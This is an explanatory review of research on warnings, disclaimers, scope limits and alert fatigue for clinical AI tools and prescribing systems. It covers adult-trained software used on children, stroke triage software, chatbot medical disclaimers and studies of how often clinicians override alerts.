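| Confidence display | "Enlarged heart: 91%. Confidence: high." | With every result, but the wording depends on the score |
| Prompt for a reason | "This patient is 9 months old. This software was not tested in patients under 18. To see the result, choose a reason: no radiologist available / second opinion / other." | Before results for patients under 18 |

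A standing disclaimer is easy to add and always appears, but it gives the doctor no information about a particular patient because the same words appear under every result. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a disclaimer of this kind, beginning "Remember to verify this information", on chatbot advice. The researchers acknowledge that its effect may not last in long-term use, and suggest showing such messages only when errors are particularly likely.

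The patient-specific message does this for age. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) proposes a more informative version that tells users how well the AI performs on particular subgroups. For the infant, the message might give the false-alarm rate in children under two. There is no such figure for a group on which the AI was not tested.

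The confidence display could mislead the doctor. The model calculates its confidence from patterns it learned in adults, and the infant's heart is large by adult standards. The surgical model was similarly overconfident about unknown instruments.

A prompt that asks for a reason makes the doctor stop and leaves a record that the hospital can review. It is also the most disruptive warning each time it appears, and a doctor in a hurry can choose "other" without thinking. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested a different way to make people engage, by rewriting a chatbot's advice so that it implied the answer without giving it. That is hard to do with a tool that outputs only one number.

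### What Dutch clinicians and AI experts asked for

For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026), Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. They showed everyone the same prediction model described in three formats: a model card, a checklist used for scientific papers, and "Model Facts", a short overview for clinicians based on drug fact boxes.

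The clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where those patients came from, how many there were and whom the developers had left out. One clinician said that doctors could forget exclusions such as pregnancy or a body mass index above 30 in daily practice. The clinicians liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most, although Model Facts lacked some of the information about patients that they wanted.

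Both groups wanted explicit limits. Many of the AI experts thought developers write the limitations sections too vaguely, and some added that developers without clinical training cannot easily tell which limitations matter. They favoured writing these sections with clinicians.

The AI experts thought the safest way to enforce the scope was to lock it in the software, by restricting the inputs or blocking predictions outside it. The clinicians were divided, and some wanted to judge for themselves whether a patient was in scope. One argued that some people in their sixties function like someone over 70, while some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. The clinicians also disagreed about pop-ups, which some thought colleagues might tire of or ignore. They expected disclaimers to go unread or be forgotten.

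The argument about age is good when age stands in for something a doctor can see, such as frailty. It is weaker when the limit exists because test data are missing, since examining a nine-month-old doesn't show a doctor how often adult software is wrong on infants.

Some kinds of misuse are also harder to prevent by locking a tool's scope. Mingels and colleagues cite INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. Others used it for decisions about the first treatment, which led to inadequate recommendations. Preventing this would have required something like a compulsory field for the date treatment ended, rather than an age limit.

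These interviews recorded clinicians' opinions, not their behaviour. The one clinician who would rather judge personally whether a patient is in scope, for example, might still miss a warning on a busy day. Of the 26 clinicians invited, eight took part, all from academic or specialist hospitals.

Clinicians and developers could agree on a tool's limits before anyone uses it. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested this idea on the moderation of online comments. They asked 240 online workers to write keyword rules to identify the comments on which a model could be trusted, and the model then acted only on those. The rules made the model's decisions more precise. But when the model had been trained on a different kind of comment, the rules and model together did worse than keyword rules with no model. By analogy, a well-chosen scope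 would reduce the errors of an ill-suited clinical model, but a hospital might do better without the model.

### Warnings about unfamiliar cases

Two studies from 2021 suggest that people don't consistently rely less on AI for patients unlike those it was tested on. If they did, a warning about such patients would add little.

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) reports large randomized experiments in which people made predictions with an AI's help. Participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in two tasks and identified a person's profession from a short biography in a third. Some cases resembled the AI's training data and others did not. For example, a model trained on older defendants can be tested on younger ones, much as a model trained on adults might be used on children.

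In the reoffending tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, including when it was wrong. On those cases, people working with the AI occasionally did better than the AI alone, but only slightly. In the profession task, where people have better intuitions, participants agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases.

*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also examined how people rely on a model when the data shift. Lai and colleagues report the result as surprising: people relied on the AI more for unfamiliar cases, on which it was less accurate. Whether people become more or less careful therefore seems to depend on the task, so a designer can't count on either.

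*Warnings and Endorsements* is the closest test of an out-of-scope warning. In its online experiments, people adjusted an AI's numerical predictions. The researchers call a case an outlier if its features are not representative of the training data. They expected people to adjust every prediction by a similar amount, even though outliers need larger adjustments.

Suppose an AI's forecasts of hospital stays are 1 day too short for familiar patients and 5 days too short for unfamiliar ones. Adding 3 days to every forecast would leave each one wrong by 2 days, but someone who knows which patients are unfamiliar can add 5 days for them and 1 day for the rest.

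The first experiment confirmed the pattern. People who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases were much further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one type. Their average deviation was 143% to 176% larger. A second experiment tested two remedies:

| Message | Reduction in average deviation |
|---|---|
| A warning on unfamiliar cases | 35% |
| An "endorsement" on familiar cases | 28% |
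| Both | 49% |

These are large effects for such simple messages, but the messages probably don't remove the whole problem. If a mixture of cases makes the deviation 2.4 to 2.8 times its usual size and the messages halve it, people are still about 1.2 to 1.4 times as far off as those who see one type of case. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments. A third experiment found that the messages also worked when some cases were only just outside the range of the training data, as a 17-year-old would be for a tool tested on patients aged 18 and over.

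An endorsement for clinical software might read "this patient is within the tested age range". It would appear for most patients, so clinicians might soon stop noticing it. It could also make them trust a wrong result, since the software can still be wrong for patients in that range.

There are two other reasons to expect a smaller benefit in hospitals. First, the warnings depended on whether a case's features really were unusual, whereas a clinical detector may raise several false alarms for every correct one. Second, the participants were correcting numbers, and a doctor cannot adjust a finding such as "enlarged heart" the way they can add days to a forecast. For an untested group, the doctor also doesn't know how large the error is and may have to disregard the result completely.

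### General reminders that AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested less specific warnings on a simulated diagnosis task. Participants decided whether a patient had a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture of tissue. An AI's suggestion appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. The AI was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same 60:40 mixture of cells. Participants then classified another 25 pictures without the AI.

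Before starting the first experiment, some participants learned that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others learned that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. In the second and third experiments, the warning was a general statement that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows errors on the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong.

| Experiment | Message | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
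|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | None | 29% | 19% |
| | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: 198 people online | None | 30% | 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: 243 people online | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend that developers emphasise the error rate over the accuracy rate. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was in the direction that supports this, but it was not statistically significant. In their follow-up comparisons, the only groups that differed significantly were the "20% wrong" group and the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

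The general warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but the same words made almost no difference in the third while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, people made errors on about 24% of these pictures with the warning and 32% without it. People who never had the AI made errors on 4%, so the warning prevented less than a third of the errors the AI added. The warning didn't make people reject correct suggestions, but the task was easy enough that they could see the right answer for themselves.

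Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not stop people from following its wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, the group that got no figure estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but still followed more of its wrong suggestions than the others did. An average error rate also poorly describes an AI like this one, which was always wrong on one kind of picture and never on the rest. A tool developed for adults may show a similar pattern when used on children. Vicente and Matute did not test a warning that named the kind of picture the AI got wrong, which would have been the equivalent of "not tested in patients under 18".

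Stronger language may not help either. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice, while others only received information. The instruction improved performance in only one of the four experiments. Overall, it had a slight tendency to make performance worse.

Another approach is to teach people how models fail before they use one. Chiang and Yin studied this with lay people (*Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, 2022). Participants in the Dutch interviews favoured e-learning and practice sessions, but people gradually forget such training.

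### Confidence displays and explanations

A confidence display is useful if it makes people rely on the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) tested uncertainty information with an online sample in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*. As their title indicates, they concluded that it helps people combine an AI's recommendation with what they already know.

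*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put less effort into a case when the AI's prediction was confident. They did this even though they gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mostly because they were too sure of their own judgement. If doctors react to confident predictions the same way, a confident score for the nine-month-old would make them look less closely at an X-ray that needs a careful reading.

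*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, suggests that people who underuse good advice may do better if the display makes the AI appear more confident than it is. A manufacturer that tuned its display this way on the tested population would put other patients at risk, because the display would also exaggerate the AI's confidence in wrong results for untested groups such as children.

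Explanations are meant to let users see for themselves when a model is wrong. Liu and colleagues let participants change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. This made the AI seem more useful when the task was to predict reoffending, but it did not improve decisions. Participants who had these interactive explanations were more likely to focus on features such as age and race, and the researchers warn that the explanations may reinforce existing biases.

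The researchers who ran the study of withheld scores had earlier run the most relevant experiment on explanations. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw explanations, which were images showing what had influenced the model.

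Diagnostic accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (7.2 to 15.5 lower) | −9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2 lower) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) includes zero. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so evidence of the bias was often on the screen. For comparison, withholding wrong scores in the team's later study brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI.

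This result matters for out-of-scope use because a model that is systematically wrong for one kind of patient is much like a model built for adults and used on children. A clinician who sees a highlighted area still has to work out that the model is using it wrongly. With a message about the patient's age, the clinician would not have to work this out, but this experiment did not test such a message.

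Apart from these clinicians, the participants in the experiments on warnings, confidence and explanations were students or people recruited online. Some of the findings from those participants probably apply to clinicians too. Vicente and Matute's participants were nearly always right without the AI, but its wrong suggestions still misled them. Bad AI advice misled the clinicians as well, so skill at a task doesn't fully protect people from it.

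The size of a warning's benefit is less likely to carry over to radiologists. Vicente and Matute's online participants read one message at the start of a task lasting about 13 minutes, with no other alerts to distract them. Radiologists might see the same message for months. However, they know that children's chests look different from adults', so a message that mentions the child's age could remind them of a difference a lay person would not know about.

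### Disclaimers in chatbots that answer medical questions

Patients and clinicians can also ask general-purpose chatbots medical questions. The usual warning there is a sentence such as "I am an AI and cannot give medical advice". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often models released between 2022 and 2025 include such a warning. In early 2025 they asked each model 500 common patient questions, three times each.

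| Year of the models' release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The decline is large, but it is measured from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates also varied widely by company and subject. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, compared with 2.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on the safety of medicines, where a dose meant for an adult could harm a child.

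Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs to the models, and report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four models from 2025, gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average over the four models and three kinds of image is about 10%, which is still a fall from 2023 but a much smaller one than reported.

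Later studies found far higher rates in some settings:

- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* covers questions about low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions, and in all of those from ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With images, the overall rate was 28%, and neither of those two models gave a disclaimer on any of the five image questions.
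- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* covers hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. GPT-4o gave a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers, although Sharma and colleagues found rates of 0% to 11.7% for versions of the same model on mammograms.

The wording of the question and the definition of a disclaimer probably explain much of the difference. Sharma and colleagues counted only statements about the model's own limits, not advice to see a doctor. For a patient with chest pain, that advice may be more useful than a reminder that a chatbot is not a physician. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* rates 908 answers to real patients' questions on a five-point scale, which is more informative because it covers both disclaimers and referrals. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are a poor guide to what users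 see today.

A disclaimer would be more useful if it appeared mainly on bad answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested whether this happens, using ten fictional eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, the comparison found almost no correlation between how often a case produced disclaimers and how often it produced potentially harmful answers, so users could not have relied on a disclaimer as a sign of danger.

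There is little evidence on how users react to warnings. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Trust was about 2 points lower on a 7-point scale when the advice was inaccurate. Still, 11% to 36% of participants rated each inaccurate answer as accurate, and the share was highest for the answer about a headache with disturbed vision. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion. The study cannot isolate those effects because the answers also differed in other ways, and participants reported only what they intended to do.

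In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) varied the position of the disclaimer in short paragraphs of advice and collected 378 ratings from 52 people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 when it was in bold at the end and 3.26 when it was in a banner at the top. These differences were not significant, and the measure itself is doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12. One participant felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which is worth following up in a larger study.

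A user who reads that a chatbot is not a doctor doesn't learn whether anyone has tested it on patients like the one in question. To warn about that, the chatbot would need details such as the patient's age, which it could ask for before answering. In the hip X-ray study, 98% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers and 61% of GPT-4o's included a follow-up question about the patient, so at least some chatbots already ask for such details.

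## What clinicians do with warnings and stated limits in daily practice

In April 2022, FDA wrote to US health care providers about imaging software used to find blocked arteries in the brain, because some providers seemed not to know what it was for. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), is direct evidence that clinicians may use an AI tool beyond its stated limits, but it gives no rate of misuse.

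### Stroke software and the scans it does not flag

A large vessel occlusion is a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. The software analyses brain scans and flags possible occlusions so that a specialist looks at those scans sooner. These products are intended only to prioritise scans, not to diagnose, and a radiologist still has to read every scan they do not flag.

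FDA reminded clinicians that software that flags suspected blockages in brain arteries cannot rule them out, and that manufacturers may not have designed or tested a product for every artery in the brain. Clinicians who don't know this may take a missing flag to mean that the arteries are clear. A patient with a suspected stroke can therefore fit the product's intended use and still have a blockage in an artery where nobody tested it. FDA advised providers to check the labelling or ask the manufacturer which arteries a product covers.

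FDA wrote in a 2022 letter that providers may not know the intended use of CADt devices. It based this concern on "information from real-world use" and did not specify how many hospitals or cases this involved. In July 2023, it updated the letter to add a new study. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* attributes the concern to that study, but FDA had raised it a year before the study appeared, and the study measured how well the software worked, not how clinicians used it.

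*Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence* (Kunst, 2023) compared two products' instructions for use with their results at two stroke centres. The table shows sensitivity as the analysis includes more arteries. The internal carotid artery carries blood into the brain, and the middle cerebral artery continues from it and then divides.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
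| Manufacturer's figure | 97% | 87.8% |
| Internal carotid and first part of the middle cerebral artery | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| The same, plus the middle cerebral artery after it divides | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| All the main arteries near their origin | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Scans with no AI result | 79 of 704 | 20 of 642 |

Both products missed about 40% of occlusions when Kunst counted all the main arteries. If 100 of 1,000 scans show an occlusion, and the software flags 60 of these and 8% of the other scans, it leaves 868 scans unflagged. Of those, 40 (about 1 in 22) have an occlusion.

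The instructions would not have helped a careful reader much. Hospital A's manufacturer stated that its product assesses the internal carotid and middle cerebral arteries, but sensitivity fell by 17 percentage points when the parts of the middle cerebral artery beyond its division were included. Hospital B's manufacturer did not specify which arteries its figure covered.

Kunst used the original radiology reports as the correct answers, so radiologists had found the occlusions that the software missed. The study doesn't show whether any of those patients waited longer because the software hadn't flagged their scans. In *AI-support for the detection of intracranial large vessel occlusions*, van Leeuwen, Becks and colleagues (2023) followed such software for a year. They note that few studies have evaluated how radiology AI performs in clinical practice.

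### Children's scans that the software never analysed

A missing flag can also mislead when a hospital has kept the software within its label. *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* (Sammer, 2022), written by a paediatric radiologist for the American College of Radiology, describes hospitals that treated both adults and children but ran triage software only on the adults. In at least a couple of instances, someone assumed that a child's scan without a flag had passed the AI's check, when the AI had never run on it.

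These are anecdotes, but they point to a weakness in input gates. A gate that silently skips children protects them from wrong results, but a skipped scan then looks the same as one in which the software found nothing. BoneView's "NOT AVAILABLE" message avoids this confusion. Sammer advises hospitals to check that radiologists and technologists know that most AI was not designed for children.

Nobody seems to have counted how often hospitals run AI tools on patients outside the stated population. Sammer knew of no publication on the safety of children in hospitals that run AI meant for adults on every patient. The 20 studies that Laborie and colleagues found in 2026 tested software on stored images, so they don't measure how often hospitals do this.

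The limited range of AI devices for children suggests that such use is common. According to *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, AI devices for children cover only 8 of the 18 clinical areas in which AI devices exist. In the other ten, a doctor who wants AI help with a child has to use a tool that is not specifically for children. Only seven companies had extended a product's original indications to include children or adolescents.

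### Whether anyone reads the instructions

There is similarly little direct evidence on whether clinicians read the instructions or model card for an AI tool. The closest evidence concerns medical devices in general. *Designing for Knowledge Generalization in Medical Device Instructions Among Health Care Professionals* reports interviews with and observations of staff who use such devices. The staff considered the instructions essential while learning, but aimed to remember enough to work without them. Some people may skip the instructions from the start because they already know similar devices.

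Skipping the manual is often reasonable for a pump or a monitor, since a user who can assemble and operate the device has learned most of what the manual teaches. But using an AI tool every day doesn't teach users which patients its manufacturer tested it on. That information can also change with a software update, after users have stopped checking the manual.

In *Impact of AI on radiology*, a 2024 survey of European radiology staff, 420 respondents reported on AI tools they used or had used. Of these, 110 (26%) knew both how the tools were classified under the medical device rules and what monitoring the rules required after sale. This is only a rough guide to whether users know a tool's limits, because someone can know that a tool is for adults only without knowing its regulatory class.

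*How AI should be used in radiology* examined the official statements of intended use for commercial products and found many of them incomplete or ambiguous. This makes off-label use more likely, even among users who read them.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports give a few examples of out-of-scope use. David Lyell and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia analysed 266 safety events from the FDA's public database that involved AI devices. According to the university's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*, problems with how people used the devices, and what they used them for, were more likely to lead to harm than problems with the data or the algorithm.

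Some users of home ECG devices had a heart attack while their device displayed "normal sinus rhythm", according to Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns*. The devices were not intended to detect heart attacks and could not do so, but some users put off seeking care because of the result. The display may have been correct about the rhythm, but the users relied on it to judge whether they were having a heart attack. A clinician makes a similar mistake by taking an unflagged scan as proof that there is no stroke.

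Adverse event reports can't show how often adverse events occur. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 reported events for 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death, but all the events came from 36 devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* explains that a high number of reports doesn't necessarily mean a product is dangerous. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, but many of the reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips.

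Out-of-scope use is especially likely to go unreported. If a tool intended for adults misses a child's pneumonia, the doctor has to notice the error, suspect the software and know its age limit before reporting the problem as misuse. Reporting is also voluntary for individual clinicians.

### Override rates for prescribing alerts

There are much better data on alerts in electronic prescribing systems. When a doctor orders a drug, the system checks it against the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, an unsuitable dose or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. A message such as "this software was not tested in patients under 18" would work in much the same way.

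*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), estimated the rate at 90%. Rates in the individual studies of the larger review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%, so either average is a poor predictor of the rate at a particular hospital.

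Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of several types of alert. In many, pharmacists or doctors judged whether each override was appropriate by checking it against the patient's records and published guidelines. The table gives the range across studies.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
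|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Drugs and kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Alerts based on the patient's age, which are the most like an age warning for AI, did relatively badly. In one outpatient study in the review, clinicians overrode 79% of these suggestions, and reviewers considered only 39% of those overrides appropriate.

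### When overriding is the right decision

Many alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant in a review of 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. That is close to the share of correct alarms in the earlier example of a statistical detector running behind an age gate.

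Doctors may also know something that the system does not take into account. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding warnings were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Previous tolerance is a good reason if it is true. "Will monitor" is harder to interpret, since it may describe a real plan or just be the quickest option on the list.

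The override rate therefore has to be read together with the share of overrides that were appropriate. If doctors at one hospital override 90 of 100 alerts and 95% of those overrides are appropriate, four or five are inappropriate. If doctors at another hospital override only 60 of 100 alerts but 30% of those overrides are appropriate, 42 are inappropriate.

Inappropriately overriding a warning can harm patients. Five of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed examined adverse drug effects, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. O'Sullivan and colleagues found only five studies that assessed clinical outcomes, so the harm is much less well measured than how clinicians respond to warnings.

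An override is harder to judge when the warning concerns an untested patient group. A doctor who sees that a patient has taken two drugs together for years has evidence that the combination is safe for that patient. If a tool for adults has read three earlier scans of a child, the doctor has no similar evidence that the tool works for that child unless someone checked the results.

### Repetition, volume and habit

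One explanation for ignored alerts is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also dismiss the occasional alert that could prevent harm. Another explanation is overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they have time to sort.

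Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, a typical clinician received about 1,000 drug alerts and more than 4,000 reminders for care such as vaccines and cancer screening. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

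Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. For example, a clinician who accepts 30% of reminders when there are two per visit would accept 21% with three and about 15% with four. The acceptance rate was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

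The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, which suggests that being busy was not the main problem. Ancker and colleagues also tracked six new reminders and did not find the decline in acceptance over time that habituation would predict. But they cite another study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. They also cite a review that found no link across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

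*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* gives some support to the idea that prescribers override a larger share of alerts when they receive more of them. Over three years, prescribers who received up to 20 alerts about drugs and kidney function overrode an average of 70% of them, compared with 90.5% for the 40 prescribers who received more than 20. Reviewers considered only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate, so most were not sensible dismissals of bad alerts.

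In both studies, the researchers compared clinicians who already received different numbers of alerts, so other differences in their patients or habits could explain part of the result. Still, a standing disclaimer appears with every result, and that repetition is a reason to doubt that clinicians will heed it.

### Why junior doctors dismiss alerts

Override records show what clinicians clicked but not what they were thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Some doctors failed to notice alerts at all. Others recognised an alert by its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole".

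Several of their reasons bear directly on the design of an out-of-scope warning:

- **Timing.** Doctors dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.
- **Length.** One doctor paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, whatever their style. "This software was not tested in patients under 18" has nine.
- **Appearance.** Colour and layout could attract attention, but one doctor stopped noticing any format after seeing it 20 times in a day.
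- **Responsibility.** Doctors gave low priority to alerts that went to a whole team. They also clicked through alerts when a senior colleague had told them what to prescribe.
- **The way out.** One doctor took a "not now" button as a sign that the alert couldn't be very important. Having to give a reason made another at least skim the text.

New doctors also learned to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to go back to dismissing alerts once nothing had gone wrong for a while. If a hospital relies on a single training session about an AI tool's limits, the effect could fade in the same way.

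Some doctors who quickly dismissed a familiar alert still found it useful because it made them think briefly about a risk. Newton and colleagues conclude that override rates and response times alone cannot measure alert fatigue. Ray and Wilson (2026) examined earlier systematic reviews and found that researchers have no clear criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present.

As far as Newton and colleagues know, none of the doctors used AI-based alerts. The researchers suggest that busy doctors could start accepting alerts automatically, instead of dismissing them, if the alerts were more accurate. Both habits can harm an out-of-scope patient, because a doctor may dismiss the warning about age and then accept the result below it.

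### Fewer, more specific and tiered alerts

Hospitals have tried to make clinicians pay more attention to alerts by showing fewer of them. But in the 2024 analysis of 16 studies, override rates remained high even after hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. If most of the remaining alerts are irrelevant, clinicians have little reason to change their habits.

Tiering sorts alerts by severity and reserves the most disruptive type for the most dangerous cases. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates* compares drug interaction alerts at a hospital site with tiers and one without. For the most severe interactions, clinicians accepted 100% of alerts at the tiered site and 34% at the other. The tiered site used a hard stop for these alerts, which left clinicians no choice, so the 100% is not evidence that they paid more attention. The second severity level gives a more informative comparison,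 with clinicians accepting 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 11% at the other, perhaps because those at the tiered site were interrupted less often and had less alert fatigue.

Clinicians can be much more likely to accept alerts based on a specific fact about the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break these drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%). The annual rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, although the number of alerts rose from 232 to 612 a year.

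Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before and 96% for those who had not. They may have accepted fewer for previous users because they had good evidence that the drug suited these patients, or because they were renewing old prescriptions out of habit. Acceptance also varied by specialty, from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care. These alerts were not compared with less specific ones, so something other than their specificity could explain the high acceptance.

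A warning about a child's age is as specific as the painkiller alert, and the doctor can check it at a glance. It is unknown whether doctors would heed it as often, because they can heed the painkiller alert by choosing another drug but may have no other tool to use if they heed the age warning.

*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that staff responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not. Postponing an interrupting alert saved them no time, partly because it came back, and the researchers suggest showing it no more than two or three times per visit. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, randomised trials support interrupting alerts. Studies of passive alerts also reported good results, but none was randomised.

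### Hard stops and delayed treatment

A hard stop is an alert that prevents the clinician from continuing. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop" in a randomised trial with 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners. The alert appeared when a clinician ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that can cause dangerous bleeding. The trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

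The hard stop succeeded 57.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% in the control group, according to Penn Medicine. But the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The two groups had 342 alerts in total, so these four serious delays followed more than 1% of the hard-stop alerts.

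Accounts differ on whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". Either way, the patients were rare exceptions that a sensible rule did not adequately provide for.

Clinicians may tolerate hard stops if they are rare. TechTarget quotes a review in which two studies reported that clinicians accepted hard stops well, and one attributed this to how rarely they appeared. The reviewers recommend involving users in the design and checking carefully for harm afterwards.

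Blocking an adult AI tool from running on a child is usually less risky than blocking a drug, because a radiologist can still read the scan. But it can cause delay where no one is available to read the scan, as in the Thai eye clinics, or where a hospital uses AI to sort its queue. The software can't flag a scan it skips, so a child's scan may wait behind flagged adult scans even if the child is just as ill. Sammer advises hospitals that use triage software only on adults to check whether children's scans now take longer to read.
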